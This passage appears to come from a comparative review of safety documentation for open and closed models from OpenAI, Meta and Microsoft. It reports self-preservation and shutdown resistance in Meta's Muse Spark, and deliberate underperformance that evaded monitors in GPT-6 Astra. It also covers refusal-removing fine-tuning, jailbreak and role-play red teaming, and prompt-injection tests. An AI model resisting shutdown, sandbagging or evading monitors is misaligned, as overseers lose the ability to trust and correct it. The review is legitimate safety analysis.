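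AI self-improvement means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on repairing real software, reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff, and replicating published research. The open models did no better than o3 or o4-mini on any of these tests. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same three tests and three more. One of the added tests involved diagnosing 20 problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve, and GPT-5 scored 2 percent on it. OpenAI judged both gpt-oss and GPT-5 to be below its High threshold.

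### The fine-tuning experiment

OpenAI announced its plans for the open models in March 2025 and postponed the release indefinitely in July because of security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. When it released the models in August, OpenAI also published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of how dangerous they could become. The study criticises the usual practice of measuring only how often the released version of an open model refuses unsafe requests, and cites reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples.

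OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b to comply brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. OpenAI then trained one version further in biology, with access to web browsing, and another in hacking. It left out self-improvement because the model was not close to the High threshold for it, and a little more training was not expected to change that.

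The main comparison was with o3. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without retraining them. The table below shows how the retrained gpt-oss-120b did on OpenAI's four biology tests. The comparisons with human experts draw on both the study and the model card.

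| Test | Against o3 | Against the other open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference | Above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answer, 80% |
| Faults in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the expert baseline |
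| Faults in unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Significantly higher than all three | Below the 80th-percentile expert, 36.4% |

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals. The released model scored zero on questions requiring long answers because it refused to answer them, and after retraining it beat the experts. The retrained model still scored below the experts on questions about laboratory faults, even though the researchers had added training aimed at that weakness.

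SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average across these tests, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Extra training improved the hacking results much less. The model's score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored zero without hints. The researchers tried several other ways to improve performance, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them.

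According to the researchers, the released gpt-oss-120b never refused the hacking tasks, so there was no hidden ability for further training to uncover. Web browsing helped in only 4 percent of attempts. They attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too early. A little more practice at hacking didn't fix these weaknesses, they explained, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work independently.

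OpenAI had cut the amount of biology in some of the training data for gpt-oss by about half, but had not done so for o4-mini. In a side experiment on this filtering, the researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini as well and found that the two models did about equally well on biology. The filtering had apparently not made gpt-oss much safer. More encouragingly, the researchers also concluded that an attacker may not get much quick benefit from adding the missing biology back.

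### How much the experiment establishes

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain. The argument depends heavily on the retrained model being weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. This is fairly convincing for hacking, because the model failed every realistic task. The margin in biology is thin, since the retrained model matched o3 on SecureBio's four tests and did slightly better on one of OpenAI's own. However, SecureBio did place it below o3 in reliability and depth after a wider assessment that included longer design tasks and experts' attempts to get dangerous help.

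Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and lacked, for instance, examples of newly discovered software flaws. The software around the model was simple, and other researchers had got better results from systems that divide a task among several agents. They also didn't try feeding large amounts of the filtered biology back into the model. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and some had margins of error several points wide. These limits make "below High" less certain than the model card's wording suggests.

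The comparison with other open models is more reliable, because the test was biased toward making gpt-oss look more dangerous than the others. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the Chinese models, so the other models' worst case is probably higher than their scores. Even so, the retrained gpt-oss was only marginally ahead on most tests. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public. The researchers cautioned against relying on this kind of comparison, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

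Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. gpt-5-thinking scored close to o3 on the biology tests, one point higher on the unpublished protocols and lower on hands-on knowledge, and SecureBio found the two models broadly similar. If scores near o3's justified precaution for GPT-5, a critic could argue that they also justified it for a retrained gpt-oss.

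OpenAI said it chose the High rating mainly to prepare for future, more capable versions of GPT-5, a reason that doesn't apply to a finished set of open weights. But precaution was also much easier for the closed model, because it meant switching on safeguards that OpenAI had already built for an earlier product. The same rating would probably have stopped the gpt-oss release, since most of those safeguards can't work on a downloaded copy. Neither document contains any sign that this influenced the decision, but it is a reason to want especially strong evidence on gpt-oss.

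The gpt-oss card and the study also differ in small ways. The researchers used a near-final version of the model, while the card covers the released one, which may be why o3 leads on hands-on knowledge in the card but trails by a point in the study. The virology test in the card's main text appears to be an older, easier version, on which people average 40 percent, while the study and the GPT-5 card use a harder one with an expert baseline of about 22 percent. Wallace and colleagues list five self-improvement tests as part of the card, but the card has results for only three. These differences don't change the conclusions, but readers need both documents for a complete account.

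### What each document leaves out

The GPT-5 card has no full equivalent of the retraining experiment. OpenAI removed GPT-5's refusals for some of its dangerous-capability tests, but the card describes no additional training to make the model as capable as possible in biology or hacking. The omission is understandable, because an attacker would have to steal GPT-5's weights to retrain it freely. Still, without that training, OpenAI has published a better estimate of the upper limit of gpt-oss's abilities than of GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model. OpenAI acknowledges that the GPT-5 results are a lower bound, and that more training or better prompting could reveal more ability.

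The GPT-5 card describes at length the safeguards against biological misuse. A fast program checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the answer falls into a dangerous category and should be blocked. These checks cover all use of gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also bans users who keep asking for such material and may report them to the police in extreme cases. The gpt-oss card could not include a similar section.

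The GPT-5 card reports three other tests that could have had counterparts in the gpt-oss card. OpenAI measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. It asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing to seek help with planning violent attacks, and they rated gpt-5-thinking's answers as safer than o3's 65 percent of the time. It also tested whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages or in the output of other software could take control of the model. The gpt-oss card has only a simpler version of the third test, in which the malicious instruction comes from the user, and does not cover the other two.

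The lack of tests with hidden instructions is probably the most serious of these gaps. OpenAI designed gpt-oss to search the web, run code and use other software, and such attacks happen during these tasks. The instruction-hierarchy results give some reason to expect a problem, since gpt-oss was worse than o4-mini at resisting instructions it should have ignored. A small company running gpt-oss has to build for itself the further layers of defence that OpenAI adds to its own products, so it would benefit from knowing how well the model resists these attacks without them.

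### Both lines after August 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models made by training gpt-oss further. They sort content according to a policy that the user writes, so a website could use them to find posts that break its rules. OpenAI didn't repeat the retraining experiment. It argued in the new models' technical report that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. This is a sensible argument about dangerous capabilities, since an attacker could already start from the original gpt-oss, but it depends on the first estimate being right and on attack methods not having improved much since.

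That second condition weakens over time. The experiment measured what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss with mid-2025 methods, and people can apply better methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist. In June 2026, OpenAI's web version of the card still had its original date, no change log and no newer estimate of the biological risk. It does include a sentence, missing from the PDF, explaining that OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get answers from the Chinese models on one biology test.

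OpenAI has kept the closed models' documents more up to date. When it changed GPT-5 in October 2025, it compared the new version with the August one on disallowed content, jailbreaks, image requests and hallucination, and published the results in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA had risen from 49 to 52 percent. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5 card on whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought. The section covers 13 evaluations and reports that gpt-5-thinking is easier to monitor than o3.

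The same evaluations would be valuable for gpt-oss, because OpenAI had encouraged developers to build this kind of monitor for it. As of June 2026, the card's passage on the chain of thought still included no such results.

OpenAI has not documented every closed model this well (it released GPT-4.1 without a system card), but the cards for its main models have become more informative. In the card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a 2026 model, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break its policies in ordinary use, which difficult test questions can't measure. It based the estimate on the mix of conversations people had with an earlier model, and predicted that 99.9534 percent of outputs would not violate the harassment policy. OpenAI also reran the deception tests from the GPT-5 card, with two additions.

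The largest change came with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the level above High, for cyberattacks. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before the launch, OpenAI had discussed this risk in *Path to Astra* and said it would limit access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

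Much of what OpenAI reports about Astra concerns how the model behaves, which is where the gpt-oss card is weakest. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

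OpenAI revised the Astra card repeatedly in its first month, and a change log at the top lists six updates. One added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in every setting. Another corrected HealthBench scores that came from a misconfigured test, and a third added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The open line has had little opportunity to catch up. OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes no open-weight model. Earlier in the year, a user on the company's forum was still asking for a successor to gpt-oss, in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought safe releases would then probably depend on new techniques, such as ways to stop users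 from retraining a model for particular harmful tasks.

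## Meta's Llama, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark documents compared

Meta has had both open and closed flagships, whereas Google and OpenAI have kept their recent flagships closed, so nobody can see what either company would publish about an open one. Through 2025, Meta's best generally available models were the open Llama models. In April 2026 it kept a new flagship, Muse Spark, closed. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small open model trained to imitate Muse Spark, and in October it released the weights of a version of Muse Spark. Readers can therefore follow Meta's documents as its policy on openness changed, and can compare those for an open and a closed model from the same summer.

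### The human studies of Llama 3

Meta released the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), a paper of about 90 pages, describes the whole family. Its safety section includes two studies of uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. Most of the tests in Google's and OpenAI's documents instead measure what a model knows or can do by itself, which is only indirect evidence of how much it would help a person.

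In the cyber study, 62 volunteers from Meta, half with hacking experience and half novices, attempted hacking challenges. Everyone first worked on one challenge with only the internet, then on another of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3. Neither group completed significantly more stages of the attack with the model's help. Because everyone used the model second, practice should have exaggerated its benefit, which makes the result a little more reassuring. But each group had only 31 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

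In the chemical and biological study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, from obtaining an agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, connected to web search, tools for running code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant uplift from using Llama 3 and judged that releasing the models carried a low risk.

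Meta says it did a preliminary study to make sure the sample was big enough, but it didn't publish the number of teams or their scores, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study could have detected. Both studies therefore stay at disclosure level 2. Meta also didn't report any attempt to retrain Llama 3 for an attack. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI later cited Llama 3 as an example of judging an open model by its refusals. Their criticism is fair about retraining, but they overlook two studies of what people could do with the model.

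### The Llama 4 card

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card and no paper. The card has a short section on critical risks, covering weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. Meta says it used expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack, but it doesn't report the results. For cyberattacks, Meta identified the abilities an attacker would need, built challenges to test for them, and ran these on Llama 4 and rival models. It concluded that Llama 4 would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack, but gave no scores for any of the models.

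Llama 4 was much stronger than Llama 3. The larger of the two versions Meta released scored 69.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.0 percent for the largest Llama 3 model. Google also published less safety evidence as its open models improved, but Gemma, unlike Llama 4, was never its developer's flagship.

The best-known criticism of Llama 4 was about its benchmark scores. According to *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, critics alleged that the training data contained answers to benchmark questions. A Meta executive denied this at the time, in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. An earlier Fortune article reported that Meta eventually admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores, and that the released version did not perform as well.

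This shows why a safety document needs to identify the exact version that the developer tested, though it isn't evidence that anything was wrong with the safety tests. It also shows the value of publishing numbers, since outsiders could compare Meta's benchmark scores with the performance of the model they had downloaded. They couldn't do the same for weapons and hacking because the Llama 4 card gave no scores for them.

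### Muse Spark's two long reports

Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, is more than 150 pages long. In a separate post about its approach to testing, Meta promised that such reports would explain its deployment decisions and disclose "where our evaluations fell short".

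Meta assessed the model under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The framework Meta had in December 2025 did not cover loss of control. In the Muse Spark report, loss of control mainly concerns whether people can still rely on their checks of a model. For example, a model might deliberately do badly in tests before release, or evade the automated systems that monitor it afterwards.

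Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards was "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because the company could not rule out that making the model public would materially contribute to a catastrophe. Part of the evidence came from tests on bottlenecks, the practical obstacles that would stop or slow a real attacker. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, 50.0 on biological threats and 92.0 on carrying out an operation. The best of three open models, which Meta didn't name, scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0 on the same tests. At least one model that anyone could download was therefore close to Muse Spark on the tests most relevant to a real attack.

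Meta then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower". The deployed system refuses dangerous requests. Meta also monitors for people who persistently try to misuse it and for suspicious behaviour over long periods. On BioTIER, a test of refusals in biology, Muse Spark scored 98.0, compared with 95.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4 for GPT-5.4 and 59.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Meta's finding that the risk was acceptable applied only to release "in Meta AI", its own assistant, where it can see the conversations and block users. On Meta's own assessment, releasing the weights in April would have meant releasing a high-risk model with its main safeguards missing or removable. This is the clearest safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed, though Meta may well have had commercial reasons too. Fortune described the model as primarily an in-house tool "at least for the moment",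 which suggests that the decision was not permanent.

Meta also published unflattering results. An AI attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation got forbidden material from Muse Spark 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On the Agentic Misalignment test, where lower scores are better, Muse Spark scored 47.7 and both rivals scored zero. Meta linked this to signs of self-preservation and resistance to shutdown in controlled settings. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any model it had examined before, which makes some of the good results harder to trust.

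Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, has more than 110 pages. Because Meta was now selling access to outside developers, who could connect the model to other software and write its standing instructions, it focused the assessment on that riskier use. Muse Spark 1.1 remained "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and Meta could no longer rule out the same rating for cyberattacks. The score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 65.4 to 92.9 percent.

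The cyber rating was cautious. On CyScenarioBench, a harder test, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 26.0 percent for GPT-5.5. Google had a similar pattern of results for Gemini 3 Pro but judged that model below its critical level. Meta and Google define their thresholds differently, so the different ratings don't prove that either company was wrong.

For some tests, Meta reports results for up to three versions of Muse Spark 1.1: the model by itself, the model with the safeguards customers encounter, and a "helpful-only" version without refusal training. This lets readers see how much of a good result comes from the model and how much from the safeguards. Scores in the April and July reports may not be comparable, because the reports give different figures for the original Muse Spark. Its figure on the main jailbreak test is 44.6 percent in April and 25.2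 percent in July, and its average on a set of biological design tasks is 46.2 in April and 39.2 in July. Comparisons between versions are more reliable within the July report, where the Agentic Misalignment score improved from 47.7 for the original to 1.1 for the new version.

### What Meta published about Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, a month after Muse Spark 1.1. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) introduced it as a model for running AI agents on personal computers. It has about 30 billion weights, and Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model. The model card is on Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for a compressed edition.

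| Hazard | Llama 4 card (open, 2025) | Muse Glimmer card (open, 2026) | Muse Spark 1.1 report (closed, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Deception | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Instructions hidden in outside content | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Content safety | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On the disclosure scale from 0 to 3, Glimmer's card scores higher than Llama 4's on three of the six hazards and lower on none. It scores lower than the Muse Spark 1.1 report on every hazard except hidden instructions.

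According to Meta, Glimmer doesn't count as "Frontier AI" under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it "moderate or lower" for all three severe risks. Meta based only the chemical and biological rating on tests of Glimmer itself. The next table compares the six published scores, in percent, with those of two other open models and the original Muse Spark.

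| Test | Muse Glimmer (open) | Gemma 4 31B (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Muse Spark 1.0 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT, molecular biology | 41.5 | 50.6 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| HPCT, human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| VCT, virology | 37.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| ProtocolQA, faults in laboratory protocols | 80.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

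Meta argues that Glimmer is about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, so it probably won't enable new threats. The scores support this, since Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model, beats Glimmer on all six tests. Google made a similar argument for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 but gave no weapons scores to support it.

The scores are less helpful for judging whether Glimmer is below "high risk" in absolute terms. Muse Spark 1.0 reached that level before safeguards, and Glimmer is 12 to 13 points behind it on molecular biology and virology but only 3 points behind on human pathogens and 2 on general biology. Meta also ran the bottleneck tests on Glimmer, which would show whether it falls short on the abilities that matter most, but published only the resulting rating. The card refers readers to the Muse Spark report for the method and gives no scores from human experts,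 so the card stays at level 2.

Meta's table also gives more information about Gemma 4's knowledge of dangerous biology than Google's own Gemma 4 documents do. Gemma 4 beat Glimmer on four of the six tests. On two of the six, molecular biology and virology, it did about as well as Google's closed flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 46.2 and 44.6 when Meta tested it for the July report. Gemini was clearly ahead on the other four. The two sets of tests were separate and may have used different settings, so small differences mean little. Even so, the virology and molecular biology scores weaken the argument that a much smaller open model needs less testing because its closed relative has already passed.

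Meta inferred Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control ratings from those of Muse Spark 1.0. It reasons that Muse Spark 1.0 received "moderate or lower" for both and Glimmer is broadly weaker, so Glimmer must be at or below the same level. This argument is sensible for hacking, since Meta based Muse Spark 1.0's rating mainly on the model's lack of ability. But the rating also relied on the model's refusals and Meta's monitoring for misuse, and people who download Glimmer can avoid both.

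The inference is much less convincing for loss of control, because a weaker model isn't necessarily better behaved. Meta's reference model had scored 47.7 on Agentic Misalignment, and Glimmer learned by imitating a member of the same family. Glimmer may have picked up the first version's bad tendencies or a later version's better behaviour. Running the Agentic Misalignment test once on Glimmer would have helped to settle this, and Meta already had the test, but the card has no score for it.

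Meta doesn't mention testing a retrained Glimmer either. It had a helpful-only version of Muse Spark 1.1, whose weights it kept private, but the card describes no equivalent for Glimmer, which anyone can retrain. OpenAI, by contrast, reserved its most aggressive retraining for gpt-oss. Meta lists fine-tuning among the purposes of Glimmer's full-precision weights, so modified versions are to be expected. The compressed edition alone had about 137,000 downloads in one month.

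For part of the content-safety testing, Meta says it evaluated systems made up of Glimmer and "those safeguards", which filter the model's inputs and outputs, but the Glimmer card never explains which safeguards it means. The Llama 4 card has nearly the same sentence but names Meta's filters, so the text seems to be left over from the older document. People who download Glimmer can run it without filters, and Meta gives no violation rate for it with or without them.

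The card is better on the risks of using Glimmer as an agent. On a version of AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions planted in outside content can take control of a model, attacks on Glimmer succeeded 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 25.6 percent for Gemma 4 and 40.3 percent for Qwen3.6, another open model. OpenAI had published no test of this kind for gpt-oss. Meta also tested whether Glimmer keeps personal information from people who shouldn't have it. Glimmer's violation score was 26.4, more than twice Gemma 4's 12.1, though Glimmer did better at using information when it should. The card covers privacy more fully than the Muse Spark 1.1 report, which has no separate section on it.

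Meta gave Glimmer less attention than it gave a single mode of Muse Spark. Muse Spark's extended reasoning mode, called Contemplating, has its own safety report, which covers a selected subset of the original tests but still has sections on chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. Glimmer is a separate model that Meta can't recall, but its model card covers severe risks in less than a page.

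### The open version of Muse Spark

Glimmer differs from Muse Spark in both size and openness, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two differences. A comparison with Meta's next open release comes much closer to doing so. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a downloadable model with 816 billion weights that can run on two high-end desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the model in the July report. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) notes that Meta ranks it below Muse Wonder, which came out the same week.

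The release of Muse Spark Open is hard to reconcile with the July findings. Before safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 was rated "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, and the same rating was not ruled out for cyberattacks. Several of the safeguards involved monitoring users. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights raise their own considerations. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met the thresholds for release. But it encourages developers to customise the model, and PyTorch's announcement mentions support for the kinds of training that could remove those safeguards.

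Meta could defend the decision if it removed dangerous knowledge from the model, made the safety training resistant to tampering, or concluded that the release adds little to what attackers already have. The last argument is plausible given the published scores, because Kimi K3 beat the original Muse Spark on three of the six chemical and biological tests in August and trailed by less than two points on two more. Meta might also have changed its rules. The October announcement refers to a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, while the July report used the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The announcement doesn't explain whether the thresholds changed along with the name.

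The post has no safety scores and would score 1 for the severe risks on its own. Meta directs readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon", whereas the full report for Muse Spark 1.1 had the same date as the release. Because the weights are already public, the most useful result would be how Muse Spark Open performs on the bottleneck tests after someone has retrained it to comply.

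Meta had been more cautious with a closed model six weeks earlier. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports that Meta held back the most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished additional safety testing. Meta could instead have released the mode and withdrawn it if the tests had gone badly.

### Why Meta's documents got longer

Meta's safety reporting grew from a few paragraphs on severe risks in the Llama 4 card to more than 150 pages for Muse Spark, just as Meta closed its flagship. Closing the model may not be what made Meta more forthcoming, because its reporting also changed between two open models. Meta published two human studies for Llama 3 but no severe-risk results for Llama 4, and something besides openness must have caused that drop.

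The change of team better explains the later rise. According to *Life After Llama*, after the trouble over Llama 4 Meta reorganised its AI labs, spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in the data company Scale AI, and made Scale's cofounder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. The new lab's safety staff wrote the Muse Spark reports. Some chapters cover subjects that no risk threshold required, such as the model's personality and what happens when it talks to itself, which probably reflect the researchers' own interests. But the same lab released Glimmer with a much thinner document, so the team's habits can't fully explain the difference.

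The new framework explains why loss of control appears in the Muse documents and not in the Llama 4 card. It doesn't explain the new detail on weapons and hacking, since Meta's old framework already covered both and Meta still published no results on them for Llama 4.

New laws may also have contributed. The European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, after Llama 4 and before Muse Spark. The Act is lighter on open-source models, but *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this exemption doesn't cover frontier models, and reports that Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. The Act would therefore give Meta a reason to document its strongest models thoroughly, open or closed, and to do less for Glimmer. However, the Act's documentation duties are mostly to regulators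 and to businesses that build on a model, and it doesn't require a public report of 150 pages.

Capability is probably the best explanation for the difference between the 2026 documents. Once Meta had judged Muse Spark to be high risk without safeguards, it had to show that the safeguards worked, which takes many pages. Meta also cites capability as its reason for exempting Glimmer from the framework. But capability can't explain why Llama 4 came with less evidence than Llama 3, since Llama 4 was the stronger model. More capable models therefore seem to get longer reports only when the developer has a team and rules that require them.

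Muse Spark Open is the best test of how openness affects Meta's safety documentation, because it comes from the same lab as Muse Spark 1.1 and is at least roughly as capable. If Meta publishes a report as detailed as the July one, plus tests of retrained versions, that would be strong evidence that Glimmer's thin card was due to its size. If Meta publishes much less about Muse Spark Open than it did about Muse Spark 1.1, lower capability wouldn't explain the difference.

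## Microsoft's Phi reports and MAI model cards compared

Microsoft is the hardest of the four companies to assess, because for years the best models in its products belonged to OpenAI. Microsoft released small open models called Phi, but its Copilot assistants relied on OpenAI's closed models, and OpenAI wrote the safety documents for those. Microsoft had no closed language model to compare with Phi until its Microsoft AI division began building its own models, called MAI.

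### When the flagship belongs to another company

Microsoft's and OpenAI's models are also related. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Microsoft made the Phi models by distilling OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. The companies loosened their partnership in April 2026, but IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI models explained* quotes Microsoft as saying that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, "will continue to be powered by OpenAI's latest models".

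Judging that assistant's safety therefore requires documents from two companies. OpenAI's system card covers the model and OpenAI's own safeguards, while Microsoft's application card covers the product. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the company has published 20 cards for applications and platforms since January 2026. One is for Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars. Microsoft tested whether jailbreaks or instructions hidden in outside content could take control of the agent, and reports "a higher degree of resistance" but no scores.

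It makes sense for each company to document the part it controls, but this can leave gaps in the documentation of some safeguards. For example, a reader can't assume that the biology monitoring described in OpenAI's GPT-5 card also covers someone who uses an OpenAI model through a Microsoft product.

Comparing a Phi report with an OpenAI system card can't isolate the effect of openness on safety documentation. The documents differ in who wrote them as well as in whether the model is open, so either difference could explain any gap between them.

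Microsoft's own closed models solve this problem only if Microsoft documents them. It named MAI-Vision-1 as an in-house model in an October 2025 Copilot announcement but had published no separate model card for it by July 2026, according to *MAI (Microsoft)* on systems-analysis.ru.

### The Phi-3 safety paper

Microsoft released three Phi-3 models in April 2024, with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion weights. The smallest could run on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft made the models safer through a "break-fix" cycle. The developers trained a model on examples of safe behaviour, ran benchmarks to choose the best versions, and passed these to Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group that attacks models to find their weaknesses. The developers then turned the failures the team found into new training examples and repeated the cycle.

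The red team imitated two kinds of attacker. One asked directly for harmful material. The other used known jailbreaks, disguised requests in simple codes, or began with innocent questions and escalated over several turns. After several rounds of the cycle, the models produced 75 percent less harmful content on the red team's prompts. The reduction may have been smaller on unfamiliar attacks, since the same team's findings had guided the training.

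Haider and colleagues also published results for rival open models. The table shows how often each model refused requests in XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that can look unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
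| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

The paper describes Llama 3 as comparable to Phi-3-medium but slightly better. This understates the difference, since Phi-3-medium refused about five times as many safe requests. Microsoft did publish the numbers, however, unlike Google for Gemma 4 or Meta for Muse Glimmer.

The paper has no tests of chemical or biological knowledge. The red team looked for harmful content about phishing and cybersecurity, but it didn't measure whether Phi-3 could carry out an attack. Microsoft also didn't report retraining the models as a hostile user might. Microsoft argued, as Google did for Gemma 2, that larger and more advanced models were already available. The argument was reasonable for models this small, which Microsoft compared with GPT-3.5. But Google published hacking scores for Gemma 2 the same year, so Microsoft could have reported similar scores.

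Microsoft disclosed a weakness in the larger of its multilingual Phi-3.5 models, released in August 2024. Fluent speakers tried to make the model produce harmful content in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but when testers drew it into role-play over several turns, it produced sexual and violent material, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

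Microsoft's more recent open-weight models include Fara-7B, which operates a computer for the user. Because it can click and type, it raises risks that Phi-3's chat tests don't cover. However, the Transparency Report's main model case study covers two closed image generators, while Fara-7B gets a couple of short descriptions and a link to an online case study.

### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft first reported in detail on the safety of one of its own closed language models in June 2026, when Suleyman (2026) announced seven in-house models in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. One of them, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model with about a trillion weights, of which it uses 35 billion at a time. Its technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI Team, 2026), is more than 100 pages long and has a chapter on red teaming and a separate section on safety evaluation.

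The document explains the safety training unusually well. Microsoft used a reward model, a program trained on human preferences, to score the model's answers during training. In an audit, the reward model gave at least a middling score to 87.8 percent of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy. Averaging that score with a safety score could therefore have rewarded a well-written but dangerous answer. Microsoft instead gave every answer that broke the policy the lowest possible reward, however good it was otherwise.

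For its jailbreak tests, Microsoft turned about 2,500 harmful scenarios into 9,500 prompts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, so lower numbers are better.

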